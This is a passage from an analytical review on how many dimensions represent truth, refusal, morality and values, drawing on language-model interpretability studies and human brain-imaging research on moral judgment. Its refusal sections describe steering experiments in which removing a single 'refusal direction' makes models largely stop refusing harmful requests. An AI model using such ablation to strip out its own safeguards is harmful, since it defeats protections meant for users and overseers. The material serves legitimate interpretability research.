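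This is a double dissociation in what a probe can read, which may differ from what the model uses. To test what a model uses, Ying and colleagues changed the activity of a smaller model, Llama-8B, as it processed 1,024 factual questions. Changing it along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while changing it along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. The direction most useful for reading truth was therefore worse for controlling it, though both effects are small. The specific directions may also have had an advantage, because the questions were all factual and the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy.

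### How many directions control refusal?

Language models refuse requests for reasons ranging from safety to confusion about what the user wants. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's internal activity could control refusals of harmful requests. Strengthening activity along this direction made models refuse even harmless requests, and removing it made them refuse less often. This suggested that different kinds of refusal might share a single dimension inside a model.

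In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concerned harmful requests, while others concerned requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. One set consisted of harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. For each kind, they found the direction that separated the model's average activity on those requests from its average activity on requests it should answer.

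The cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of 53° to 66°. The directions also formed groups, with safety refusals closer to each other than to refusals of vague or impossible requests. If every pair had a cosine of 0.5, the participation ratio of the 11 directions would be

$$\frac{11}{1+10\times0.5^2}\approx3.1$$

The code for refusal would thus have more than one effective dimension, but far fewer than 11. This estimate is rough because a cosine weights all directions in activation space equally, even those along which the activity barely varies. When Ying and colleagues compared their truth probes, ordinary cosines accounted for 56% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, while cosines that gave more weight to directions with more variance accounted for 98%.

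Despite the angles between them, the 11 directions had nearly the same effect when Joad and colleagues strengthened them. In one model, Gemma-2-9B, each direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones. Rates so close to 100% would hide many differences, but the directions also had similar effects at lower strengths. (There were exceptions. In Qwen-7B, the direction for incomplete requests produced refusals only about half the time.)

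The manner of refusing did change. One direction made models stress that they were not human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others led to warnings about harm or the law. Joad and colleagues describe the shared effect as a single control knob. But they scored each answer only as a refusal or not, which can't reveal more than one dimension of control. If they had also scored the style of refusal, they would have needed more than one direction to control the result.

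They also used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active during refusals. A small core of features recurred across many kinds of refusal, and a larger number appeared in only one or a few. The directions may differ but have similar effects because each is a different mixture of features that includes the shared core.

Removing activity had less uniform effects than adding it. When Joad and colleagues removed the main safety direction, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were vague or beyond their abilities, so those refusals must depend partly on something other than that direction.

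Wang and colleagues set a stricter test for steering dimensionality, which requires that adding activity and removing it both work and that the answers remain coherent. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B.

One direction was enough to control safety refusals, and adding more made little difference. In Qwen, three different ways of choosing the direction all worked. A steering dimensionality of 1 therefore means that control needs only one direction, even though any of several in the model would work.

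The other behaviour was general refusal, such as when a system instruction tells a model to decline every request and it refuses to explain how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Even five directions did not reliably control this behaviour. In Llama, adding more than three directions brought little further improvement, and removing them never suppressed the refusals effectively. In Qwen, removing directions did affect refusals, but it also made many answers incoherent.

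One successful direction proves that one is enough, but the failure of these five doesn't prove that general refusal needs more than five dimensions. A better choice of five might work, or the behaviour might not be controllable in this way at all. Wang and colleagues also found that removing the safety directions had little effect on general refusals. For a double dissociation, removing the general directions would have to suppress general refusals and spare safety refusals. In Llama, removing them suppressed neither kind effectively, and in Qwen the incoherent answers make the result hard to interpret.

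The code for refusal can therefore have several dimensions even where one direction is enough to control it. The number of dimensions also depends on what counts as refusal. In these two models, one direction can control refusals of harmful requests, but it hardly works when a model declines a physics question because it was told to. A researcher who counts both as refusal may conclude that refusal is several things. Another who counts only refusals of harmful requests may disagree, but both could be right about the model and differ only in how they define refusal.

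## Moral judgment in the brain, one thing or many

Whether refusal is one thing or several depends partly on which refusals researchers count. The same problem is larger for morality, because people call acts as different as theft, insults and incest wrong. Young and Dungan's remark that morality "may be many things" comes from a review of about ten years of brain research on moral judgment. The review contains two arguments that address different questions.

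### Everywhere and nowhere

The earliest studies looked for a part of the brain devoted to morality. Researchers scanned people as they read moral statements, such as "We break the law when necessary", and non-moral ones, such as "Stones are made of water". The moral statements produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (VMPC), low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and similar comparisons found several other regions. But neuroscientists already associated these regions with emotion or theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and intend. Researchers therefore began to study emotion and theory of mind as parts of moral judgment instead of trying to control for them.

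Young and Dungan argue from this work that morality is everywhere in the brain:

1. Moral judgment depends on emotion, theory of mind and other general abilities, such as working out what caused what.
2. These abilities use regions all over the brain.
3. So moral judgment uses regions all over the brain, and morality may be many things.

They also argue that it may be nowhere:

1. A uniquely moral region would have to serve only moral judgments, and all of them, whether they concern harm, fairness, loyalty, respect or purity.
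2. No region that researchers have found meets this standard.
3. So there is no evidence of a uniquely moral region, and perhaps none exists.

The evidence that moral judgment depends on emotion and theory of mind is strong, because some of it comes from brain damage and stimulation. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (VMPC) are unusually willing to approve of pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. They also judge attempted harms, such as failed murders, more leniently than accidental harms, which reverses the normal pattern. When researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, a region that supports theory of mind, people gave less weight to intentions and more to outcomes.

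In *How does morality work in the brain?*, Pascual, Rodrigues and Gallardo-Pujol (2013) listed 17 regions that studies had linked to morality and concluded that none was unique to it. Such a list is likely to be long, because the studies used tasks as different as giving to charity, punishing people and assessing someone else's pain. Even if each task activated only one region, the combined list could cover much of the brain.

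The claim that morality is many things follows from the fact that moral judgment depends on several abilities, not from where in the brain those abilities are located. Moral judgment would still depend on both emotion and theory of mind even if they used the same cubic centimetre of cortex.

The number of abilities people use to make a moral judgment also doesn't tell us how many dimensions the judgment has. Young and Dungan point out that people can judge a cylinder's volume from its height and radius without a special faculty for volume. They use this example to show that moral judgment may not need its own faculty, but it also shows that several inputs can produce one quantity. A cylinder with a radius of 2 and a height of 3 has the same volume as one with a radius of 1 and a height of 12. Although volume depends on two inputs, it can only increase or decrease. In the same way, people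 might combine emotions, intentions and outcomes into a single quantity, how wrong an act is.

### What a dedicated region would show

By Young and Dungan's standard, a moral region must serve only moral judgments and must serve all of them. Meeting the first condition would show that morality has a brain region of its own. Meeting the second would suggest that moral judgments have something in common, even if the region also did other things.

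The lack of a region that serves only moral judgments is therefore not evidence of how many dimensions morality has. Face-selective cortex responds mainly to faces but represents them along many dimensions. Volume has only one dimension, and as far as anyone knows, no region is dedicated to it.

Young and Dungan's two conclusions seem paradoxical together. If nearly the whole brain contributes to moral judgment and no part of it is specifically moral, "the moral brain" is just the brain, and a neuroscience of morality seems to have no subject. Greene (2018), in *Can We Understand Moral Thinking without Understanding Thinking?*, agrees that morality isn't "a thing" in the brain, but compares it to the category of vehicles. A motorcycle works more like a lawn mower than like a sailboat, and a sailboat works more like a kite than a motorcycle does, but both are vehicles because of what they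 do. Greene suggests that the different kinds of moral thinking likewise share the function of letting otherwise selfish individuals enjoy the benefits of living together.

This resolves the paradox, because a category can be worth studying even if it has no mechanism of its own. It leaves the number of dimensions open, because things with the same function can still differ in many ways, as vehicles do in speed, range and capacity.

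### Harm, or several foundations?

Psychologists disagree about whether moral judgments have a common basis. Monists, such as Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray, hold that all moral judgments are based on perceived harm. On this view, people who condemn a seemingly victimless act see it as harmful, perhaps to the person who does it or to society. Pluralists, such as Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt, hold that people have several distinct moral concerns.

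Graham and Haidt's version of pluralism is Moral Foundations Theory. As Khoudary, Hanna and colleagues (2022) explain in *A functional neuroimaging investigation of Moral Foundations Theory*, it holds that all humans are predisposed to learn rules about certain parts of social life and to treat breaking them as wrong. People and cultures differ in how much weight they give to each of these foundations:

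| Foundation | Main concern | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting others from harm | Individualizing |
| Fairness | Cooperating and not cheating | Individualizing |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | Binding |
| Authority | Respecting leaders and social rank | Binding |
| Sanctity, or purity | Avoiding degradation | Binding |
| Liberty | Resisting oppression | Added later, partly to describe libertarians |

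The individualizing foundations protect people's rights, and the binding ones hold groups together. Studies suggest that liberals care mainly about the individualizing foundations, while conservatives care about all of them roughly equally. The theory also explains the foundations in evolutionary terms. *Moral foundations theory, political identity, and the depiction of morality*, for instance, traces fairness to pressures that rewarded cooperation and discouraged free-riding.

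Monists and pluralists can agree that people are able to give an act a single rating for wrongness, $W$. If $H$ is how harmful the act seems and $F_1,\dots,F_6$ are how badly it violates each foundation, their positions are roughly

$$W=g(H)\qquad\text{and}\qquad W=g(F_1,F_2,\dots,F_6)$$

They disagree about whether two acts that seem equally harmful can still differ in wrongness, for example because one of them is also impure.

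A widespread neural correlate of moral judgment fits both monism and pluralism. To judge how harmful an act is, people may have to imagine the victim's suffering, work out what the agent intended and remember similar cases. Most of the evidence from brain damage and stimulation also concerns harm, such as pushing a man off a bridge or trying to kill someone. Monists and pluralists should therefore both expect moral judgment to involve much of the brain, so the likelihood ratio between the two positions is close to 1.

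### What people's ratings suggest

Dungan and Young (2011) proposed comparing the mental processes behind different kinds of moral judgment, with harm and purity as the test case. *Illuminating the conceptual structure of the space of moral violations* (Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues, 2017) made this comparison using 48 short stories. Half described harm, either physical (such as poisoning) or psychological (such as insults). The other half described impure acts, either incest or contact with possible sources of disease, such as drinking human blood.

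In the scanner, 39 people rated how wrong each act was on a scale from 1 to 4. Each person read half the stories as accidents and half as intentional acts. Other people rated the acts online for properties such as harmfulness. The averages were as follows, and only numbers in the two wrongness columns share a scale with certainty:

| Kind of act | Harm to others | Harm to self | Disgust | Wrongness, accidental | Wrongness, intentional |
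|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 6.29 | 4.22 | 2.42 | 1.70 | 3.67 |
| Psychological harm | 4.89 | 3.99 | 1.85 | 1.71 | 3.17 |
| Incest | 4.51 | 5.47 | 3.34 | 1.93 | 3.50 |
| Contact with disease | 2.83 | 5.71 | 3.69 | 1.47 | 2.39 |

Harm to others nearly predicts the order of wrongness for intentional acts, but people judged incest worse than psychological harm even though they thought it did slightly less harm to others. Adding harm to self gives totals of 10.5, 8.9, 10.0 and 8.5, which puts all four kinds of act in the right order. Disgust alone would put contact with disease at the top, but people judged it least wrong.

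These averages favour monism, though four numbers are easy to fit. They also reveal an ambiguity in monism, because perceived harm here consists of two ratings that do not rise and fall together. Even if all wrongness comes down to harm, harm itself may have more than one dimension.

The effect of intention is harder for monists to explain. Acting on purpose rather than by accident raised an act's judged wrongness by 1.97 for physical harm but only 0.92 for contact with disease. Pluralists can argue that people judge purity by different rules. A monist might reply that a bad intention matters less when an act does little harm to others. The other two averages roughly fit this reply, since psychological harm and incest fall between physical harm and contact with disease both in how much they harm others and in how much intention mattered (1.46 and 1.57).

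In *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others*, Chakroff, Dungan and Young (2013) analyzed data from 331 people, each of whom rated four acts. They combined ratings of anger and damage into a harmfulness score, and ratings of disgust and unnaturalness into an impurity score. The two scores had a correlation of 0.76. If they have equal variance, their participation ratio is $2/(1+0.76^2)$, or about 1.3, so they behave more like one quantity than two. Part of the correlation may arise because some people rate everything harshly.

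However, people rated the impure acts as clearly more impure than the harmful acts (5.1 and 4.2 out of 7), while rating the two kinds of act as about equally harmful (4.3 and 4.4). The ratings therefore have a second, smaller dimension that distinguishes between kinds of act.

### Three kinds of wrongdoing in the scanner

Parkinson, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2011), in *Is Morality Unified?*, looked for such distinctions in the brain. They wrote stories about physical harm, dishonesty and sexual acts that most people find disgusting, along with morally neutral stories. They tested these on 75 people and kept 14 of each type. They kept a moral story only if at least 80% of the test readers placed it in its intended category, no more than 20% placed it in either of the others, and between 30% and 70% considered the act wrong. They wanted this split in opinion so that they could compare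 people who condemned an act with people who did not.

In the main experiment, 38 people read the stories in a scanner and judged each act "wrong" or "not wrong". For each category, Parkinson and colleagues compared brain activity for acts the person judged wrong with activity for neutral stories. Harmful acts activated areas involved in understanding actions, dishonest acts activated areas involved in theory of mind, and disgusting acts activated areas involved in emotion, including the amygdala.

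Only one cluster, of 28 voxels (less than a cubic centimetre), was significantly more active for all three. It was in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, above the VMPC in the middle of the frontal lobes. It also responded to harmful and dishonest acts that people judged not wrong. The researchers had chosen moral stories that divided opinion and neutral stories that did not, so the cluster may have been responding to uncertainty.

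Parkinson and colleagues concluded that moral judgment is not a wholly unified faculty. The small overlap is weak evidence for this, because a region had to pass the statistical threshold three times to count as shared. If a shared region had a 60% chance of passing each time, independently, it would pass all three only 22% of the time. (The real comparisons were not independent, since all three used the same neutral stories.)

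Each category also activated several regions, which is a reason not to treat the number of active regions as the number of dimensions. Disgusting acts activated more than a dozen clusters, and harmful acts eight. If each cluster represented a separate moral dimension, harm alone would have eight dimensions.

The differences between the categories are better evidence, since they show that the brain doesn't respond to all three in the same way. But Parkinson and colleagues found no significant difference between "wrong" and "not wrong" judgments within any category. They acknowledge that they may have had too little data to detect one, and say that the stories' content seems to explain the differences between categories better than how wrong people thought the acts were.

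### Shared regions with distinct patterns

In 2023, Frederic Hopp, René Weber and colleagues published a larger test based on Moral Foundations Theory. UC Santa Barbara's *Moral reasoning displays characteristic patterns in the brain* describes how 64 people in a scanner rated short descriptions of acts that violated particular foundations, such as cheating on a test. For comparison, they also rated breaches of social convention, such as drinking coffee with a spoon.

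Moral violations in general activated a network that included the medial prefrontal cortex, the temporoparietal junction and the posterior cingulate. This network overlapped strikingly with the regions people use for theory of mind. But finer patterns of activity let a classifier identify which moral foundation an act had violated. Hopp compared this with the ventral temporal cortex, which responds to both faces and houses, but with different patterns.

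The researchers took the classifier's success as support for pluralism. In PsyPost's *New neuroscience research provides fascinating insights into the mystery of moral cognition* (2023), Weber said moral judgment is diverse because people in groups have to solve many problems of cooperation. Hopp said the shared regions also mean monism and pluralism need not exclude each other.

People took longer to judge the moral violations than the breaches of convention, so the shared network may partly reflect longer thought. And a classifier can tell categories apart even if they differ only in degree. If people thought cheating was worse than disloyalty, and murder worse than both, a single dimension of brain activity could separate all three. Ruling this out would require the classifier to distinguish violations of different foundations that people consider equally wrong.

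Khoudary and colleagues tried to count the dimensions. They scanned 27 people who read 15 one-sentence descriptions of each of eight kinds of act. Seven kinds covered the six foundations, with care split into physical and emotional harm, and the eighth was breaches of convention. The researchers searched for latent variables, each of which pairs a pattern of activity across the brain with a pattern of differences between the eight kinds of act. These variables are uncorrelated with each other, and the method could find at most seven because there were eight conditions.

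The analysis found two dimensions, which together accounted for 47.5% of the covariance between the task and brain activity. A third fell exactly on the threshold for significance. One of the two mainly separated breaches of convention from most of the moral violations, and it also separated purity from every other moral foundation. The other separated physical harm from loyalty, fairness and convention.

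A single scale of wrongness doesn't explain these results well. Loyalty and purity contributed most to the difference between moral violations and breaches of convention, yet people rated disloyal acts the least wrong of the moral violations and impure acts the most wrong. Khoudary and colleagues concluded that they had good evidence for pluralism but only weak evidence that the brain is organized around these particular foundations. Activity differed significantly between the individualizing and binding groups only after the researchers removed authority from the binding group, which they decided to do after seeing the first results.

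Two is unlikely to be the true number of dimensions, because a larger study could detect weaker ones. Even with unlimited data, we have no reason to expect one latent variable for each foundation. If two foundations had equally strong patterns that partly overlapped, this kind of method would find the sum of the two patterns and the difference between them, each of which mixes the two foundations.

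More recently, *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature Robustly Predicts Graded Computations*, a preprint, describes a pattern of brain activity that predicts how wrong a person will judge an act to be. The researchers used scans of 151 people from several datasets and cultures, developing the pattern with data from 64 of them and testing it on the rest. Accurate predictions relied on a circuit spread across the cortex and deeper parts of the brain. A rating of wrongness is a single number, so here a one-dimensional moral quantity has widespread correlates. The study also examined brain systems for wrongness specific to care, fairness or purity, so a shared pattern doesn't rule out further dimensions.

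### Different stories or different judgments?

To interpret distinct patterns, we need to separate the response to a story from the response to its wrongness. Suppose that reading a story of type $c$ produces an average pattern of activity $m_c$, and that judging the act wrong adds a further pattern $d_c$. Comparing harmful and impure acts that people judge wrong then gives

$$(m_{\text{harm}}-m_{\text{purity}})+(d_{\text{harm}}-d_{\text{purity}})$$

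Even if judging an act wrong always adds exactly the same pattern of brain activity, a classifier might easily tell harm from purity by detecting that one set of stories is about violence and the other about sex.

*MoralNet* (2025) shows how easily this could happen with pictures. Thirty people looked at 120 images from ten moral categories, and a classifier could tell every pair of categories apart using only activity in the occipital lobe, which mainly processes vision. The occipital lobe may receive some information about morality from other regions, but the simplest explanation is that the images in different categories looked different.

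A less obvious difference between written stories is whom the act affects. Chakroff and colleagues note that typical harm stories have a victim, while in typical purity stories people mainly affect themselves. To separate the type of violation from its target, they included acts such as harming oneself and defiling someone else. After they adjusted for the overlap between harm and impurity scores, people saw self-harm as more impure than harmful, and defiling others as more harmful than impure. Social conservatism predicted harsher judgments more strongly for acts directed at oneself than for acts directed at others, but not more strongly for impure acts than for harmful ones. A brain region that responds to whether an act has a victim could therefore be mistaken for one that responds to harm.

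Pluralists can reasonably reply that moral foundations are sensitivities to particular kinds of event, so differences in content are part of what the theory describes rather than a confound to remove. An incest story without sex or family would no longer be about incest. Parkinson and colleagues likewise argue that moral violations are diverse by nature and share family resemblances instead of one defining feature. Moral Foundations Theory also doesn't predict a separate brain region for each foundation. As Khoudary and colleagues point out, its developers say that foundations are not "spots in the brain", so the failure to find such spots doesn't count against the theory.

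Some of Wasserman and colleagues' results support this reply. They measured how similar the brain activity patterns were for each pair of stories. Physical and psychological harm produced similar patterns in the precuneus, towards the back of the brain, even though poisoning and insults have little in common on the surface. Impure acts produced similar patterns in different regions, including the left inferior frontal gyrus, where the patterns also partly followed how disgusting the acts were.

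But the precuneus also showed similarities between harmful and impure acts, so it may respond to moral violations in general. Purity violations also had less in common with each other than harm violations did. Incest and contact with disease produced largely different maps of brain activity, and when the researchers sorted the stories by people's ratings, the two formed separate groups. If distinct patterns are enough to establish separate foundations, purity may be two foundations rather than one.

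The reply also leaves open whether the foundations lead to different kinds of moral judgment or are only different routes to the same kind. For comparison, a building's smoke, gas and burglar detectors may all ring the same bell, which varies along only one dimension, loudness. To show that there are several kinds of moral judgment, pluralists need evidence that people do different things with them. The smaller role of intention in judgments of purity may be such evidence.

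An experiment could test this by changing whether an act is wrong while keeping its content almost the same. One pair of stories might describe a punch in a boxing match and the same punch in an argument, and another might describe sex between two unrelated adults and sex between siblings. Subtracting the permitted version from the wrong one would remove most of $m_c$ and leave an estimate of $d_c$ for harm and for purity. Estimates that pointed in the same direction would favour a shared quantity of wrongness, while estimates that reliably pointed in different directions would favour the pluralists.

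Researchers could begin with Wasserman and colleagues' stories, which already have accidental and intentional versions and publicly available scans. However, intention changes the same way in every pair, so a shared direction might represent intention instead of wrongness. The boxing and sibling stories avoid this problem because the acts are intentional in both versions.

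## Values in language models, widely encoded but of disputed dimensionality

The dimensions of moral concepts should be easier to count in language models than in brain scans, because researchers can record every unit and present as many sentences as they like. But they still have to choose what to compare those concepts with, and that choice can change the count even if the model's activity stays the same.

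### Six directions for six foundations

Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for the six moral foundations in OLMo-2 1B. At every layer, each probe classified at least 14 of 16 new sentences correctly. A related model, OLMoE-1B-7B, has 64 modules called experts in each layer and sends each word to eight of them. Earlier work by Reblitz-Richardson found moral content about equally readable in all the experts, with none specializing in it.

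Moral content is therefore at least as widespread in these models as Young and Dungan found it to be in the brain. Its spread is equally weak evidence of many dimensions, because the layers share a residual stream and all the experts in a layer take their input from it. The first layer can also do little to combine the words of a sentence, so a probe there may depend mainly on vocabulary.

The angles between the probes' directions are more informative. In the middle of the network, the average cosine between two foundations was 0.26, an angle of about 75°. Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic, and their average cosine was 0.013, which is almost at right angles. The moral directions therefore share something but are far from identical.

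### Why the count was always five

Reblitz-Richardson also reports that the six directions span five effective dimensions at every layer, meaning that five perpendicular components are needed to account for 90% of the variance among them. The analysis first subtracts the average of the six directions from each one. The six remainders therefore add up to zero, so each is the negative of the sum of the other five, and together they can't span more than five dimensions.

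A count of five does not rule out a "collapse" into a single moral detector, although Reblitz-Richardson, who acknowledges that five is the maximum, argues that it does. If every pair of directions has the same cosine $c$, the remainders have five eigenvalues of $1-c$, whatever $c$ is. Each accounts for 20% of the variance, so it always takes all five to reach 90%. Six directions only 8° apart would give the same count as six at right angles. The count was already five before the model had any training, when the probes' accuracy was no better than chance.

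Without the subtraction, the eigenvalues do depend on the cosine. Six directions of length 1 have one eigenvalue of $1+5c$ and five of $1-c$. For a cosine of 0.26, these are 2.3 and 0.74, and the participation ratio is

$$\frac{6^2}{2.3^2+5\times0.74^2}\approx4.5$$

The table applies this formula to other cosines, treating every pair as if it had the average value.

| Directions | Cosine | Participation ratio | Count after subtracting the average |
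|---|---|---|---|
| Six non-moral concepts | 0.013 | 6.0 | 5 |
| Six moral foundations | 0.26 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Invented example | 0.9 | 1.2 | 5 |
| Invented example | 0.99 | 1.02 | 5 |

The cosines are therefore evidence against a single moral detector, even though the number five isn't. But the ratio of 4.5 is probably too high. Each probe learned 2,049 numbers from only 64 sentences, so its direction is partly noise, which lowers the cosines between probes. When Reblitz-Richardson retrained the probes on resampled sentences, the new directions mostly had a cosine of just over 0.8 with the originals in the later layers. If the originals are about that close to the directions that unlimited data would give, and their errors are unrelated, noise would multiply each cosine by about $0.8^2$, or 0.64. The true average would then be about 0.41, with a participation ratio of 3.3. Noise alone could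 not explain the result, since six probes for the same direction would still have an average cosine of about 0.64.

The directions also depend on the choice of sentences. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis in a larger model, OLMo-2 7B, with 30 short stories that other researchers had written and tested. Each foundation's direction in these stories had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with its direction in the original sentences. The directions for two different foundations within the original sentences were more alike than that. With five stories per foundation, some of the mismatch must be noise, but each direction may also reflect the subjects and style of the sentences used.

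The six directions may share something other than morality. Moral sentences are often emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson notes that the comparison doesn't separate moral content from emotional content. The non-moral concepts were also a miscellaneous set, including tense and topic, which have little obvious in common. Six kinds of illness or six kinds of quarrel might share a direction just as the moral foundations do.

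The foundations are also not the main way the model's activity differs between moral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson clustered the activity without labels, the clusters barely matched the foundations, scoring 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The directions did not fall into the individualizing and binding groups that Moral Foundations Theory describes, but that test was too weak to settle the matter. Six foundations can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the p-value could not fall below 0.10.

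Moral dilemmas add further directions. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, each pitting one moral foundation against another. In one example, a nurse breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. Only about 12% of a dilemma's direction (by squared length) lay in the plane spanned by its two foundations' directions, compared with 4% for planes of unrelated foundations. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the conflict itself. But the dilemmas were short stories, while the sentences for the foundations were plain statements, so some of the remaining 88% probably reflects writing style.

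### The same activity, three different answers

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied five foundations (all but liberty) in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They describe the foundations as "highly separable linear axes" and argue that this supports pluralism over the view that morality is all about harm.

The method finds a foundation's direction by averaging the activity for about 200 one-sentence stories and subtracting the average for a contrast set, which can cover either the other foundations or breaches of social norms.

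Contrasting each foundation with the others makes the directions look distinct whatever the model represents. If $m_i$ is the average activity for foundation $i$, its direction is

$$v_i=m_i-\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{j\neq i}m_j$$

Across the five directions, each $m_i$ appears once with a weight of 1 and four times with a weight of −¼, so the directions add up to zero. If they all have length $L$ and their average pairwise cosine is $\bar c$, the squared length of their sum is $5L^2+20L^2\bar c$, which is zero only if $\bar c$ is −0.25. The same constraint made it hard to interpret the low similarities that van Dyck and colleagues found between dimensions of the face area.

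A common baseline has the opposite effect, because every direction then includes the same subtracted average. For example, suppose the averages for all the moral and neutral sets are equally far from a central point, in directions at right angles to each other. Three researchers could get three different answers from this one arrangement:

| What the researcher subtracts from each foundation's average | Cosine between directions | Participation ratio of five directions |
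|---|---|---|
| The average of the other four foundations | −0.25 | 4 |
| One neutral average, the same for all | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| A separate neutral average for each foundation | 0 | 5 |

Reblitz-Richardson's results with non-moral concepts are close to the last two rows. The average cosine was 0.013 with separate neutral sentences and 0.53 with one shared set. Using a shared set can therefore create a common direction even among unrelated concepts. The figure of 0.26 for moral concepts came from separate neutral sentences, so a shared set doesn't explain it.

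Yu and colleagues used the social-norm baseline for their main results, including the test of separability. They measured how far the activity for human-labelled Reddit posts lay along each direction. In the base models, which have learned only to predict text, posts about each foundation scored higher on average than posts about social norms. The separation was modest even in the clearest case, Qwen2.5-7B, where a random post about a foundation outscored a random social-norm post 66% of the time (chance is 50%).

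This test can't distinguish pluralism from monism, because it compares each foundation with social norms instead of with the other foundations, so a model with a single direction for harm could pass it for all five.

Yu and colleagues' comparisons between pairs of foundations are more useful, and they don't show five separate axes. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they were 0.07 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random post about the higher-scoring foundation would outscore a random post about the other 52% of the time. Sanctity and authority were 0.82 apart, which corresponds to 72%. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models. Yu and colleagues suggest that care and sanctity stand apart, while fairness, loyalty and authority form a cluster. The averages of three groups always lie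 in a plane, so this pattern needs at most two dimensions.

Even perfect separation would be weak evidence for pluralism, because a language model has to distinguish stories about injuries from stories about incest in order to predict their words. As with people, a better test would be whether the foundation still affects the model's ratings of wrongness among stories it rates as equally harmful.

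Yu and colleagues found evidence from steering that the directions affect the models' answers. Adding activity along a foundation's direction raised the model's score for that foundation on a moral questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered the score. The response was close to linear in 68 of 70 cases. But the main results report only each direction's effect on its own foundation. If every direction includes a shared moral component, the care direction might also raise the scores for loyalty and sanctity. The full table of all five directions' effects on all five scores would show how many independent kinds of control the directions provide.

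They also used sparse autoencoders to look for finer distinctions. Some of the features were plausible parts of a foundation, such as physical suffering and emotional distress for care. Others were much less plausible. One "authority" feature was for mentions of assistants and their job titles, and a "fairness" feature responded to the grading of scientific evidence. Labels like these are another reason not to treat the number of features as the number of dimensions.

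### A circle of values

Moral Foundations Theory doesn't say how many dimensions a model should use, but another theory of values comes closer. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten basic values and arranged them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature), tend to go together, while values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, tend to conflict. The ten fall into four groups:

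| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Conservation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | Self-enhancement |

Hedonism, the tenth, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

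If the similarity between two values is the cosine of the angle between them on the circle, two dimensions are enough for all ten. For values at angles $a$ and $b$,

$$\cos(a-b)=\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b$$

so each value needs only two numbers, its cosine and its sine.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found a similar result in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of the ten values, they derived one direction from responses that expressed the value without instruction and another from responses to instructions to prioritize it, then extracted what the two directions had in common. Two components explained 72.5% of the variance among the ten resulting directions, whereas two components would explain about 22% for ten unrelated directions of equal length.

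The remaining 27.5% still matters. If the first two components are equally large and the rest of the variance is spread evenly, the participation ratio is about 3.7, and any other division gives a lower number. The value directions thus have roughly two to four effective dimensions at most, far fewer than ten. (The ratio could also be below two if the first component is much larger than the second.)

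Two large components don't guarantee that the values form a circle, so Han and colleagues rotated and scaled their map of values to fit Schwartz's. For the four groups of values, the fit explained about 60 to 70% of the variation, but four points are fairly easy to fit. For all ten values, the map matched Schwartz's better than random directions did.

Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested the circle with a 20-value version of the theory. They compared the cosine between every pair of directions with the cosine the circle predicts. In Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the best method gave a rank correlation of 0.51, so the circle accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the ranks. The reported p-value, below $10^{-13}$, overstates the evidence because it treats the 190 pairs as independent, although they come from only 20 directions.

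The result depended on how the researchers found the directions. Methods that average differences in activity gave correlations of 0.27 to 0.51 with the circle. Methods that search for whatever activity produces the desired answers gave only 0.03 to 0.12, although Abootorabi and colleagues report that the directions they found steered the model comparably well. A set of directions can therefore control how a model expresses values without reflecting how people's values are related. The correlations were also lower in the version of the model trained to follow instructions, where the highest was 0.33.

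In an earlier study, *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to find value directions in Llama-2-7b-chat. Values in the same group tended to have similar directions, but so did some opposed values, such as security and self-direction, which is a clear exception to the circle. They conclude that the model's understanding of values partly conflicts with people's.

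A shared component might explain this instead. Suppose each direction is the sum of a part $g$ that all values share and a part of length 1 that follows the circle perfectly. If $g$ has squared length $s$ and is at right angles to the circle, the cosine between two values $\theta$ apart is

$$\frac{s+\cos\theta}{s+1}$$

With $s=2$, two exactly opposite values have a cosine of 0.33. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average direction before comparing values, which removes $g$ and restores the cosine to −1. Jin and colleagues appear to have compared the directions without this subtraction. Subtracting the average also hides how large the shared part is, so Abootorabi and colleagues' cosines can show whether values form a circle, but not whether a model also has one large "value" dimension.

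The examples used to find a direction can also distort it. When Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for texts about security, many of them concerned digital or financial security, while the contrasting texts covered other subjects. The two sets shared only three of their 25 most frequent words. A probe trained on these texts could have learned to detect computers and money instead of the value. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each text to express the opposite value in the same setting, which raised the number of shared words to 17.

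### When narrow training changes many behaviours

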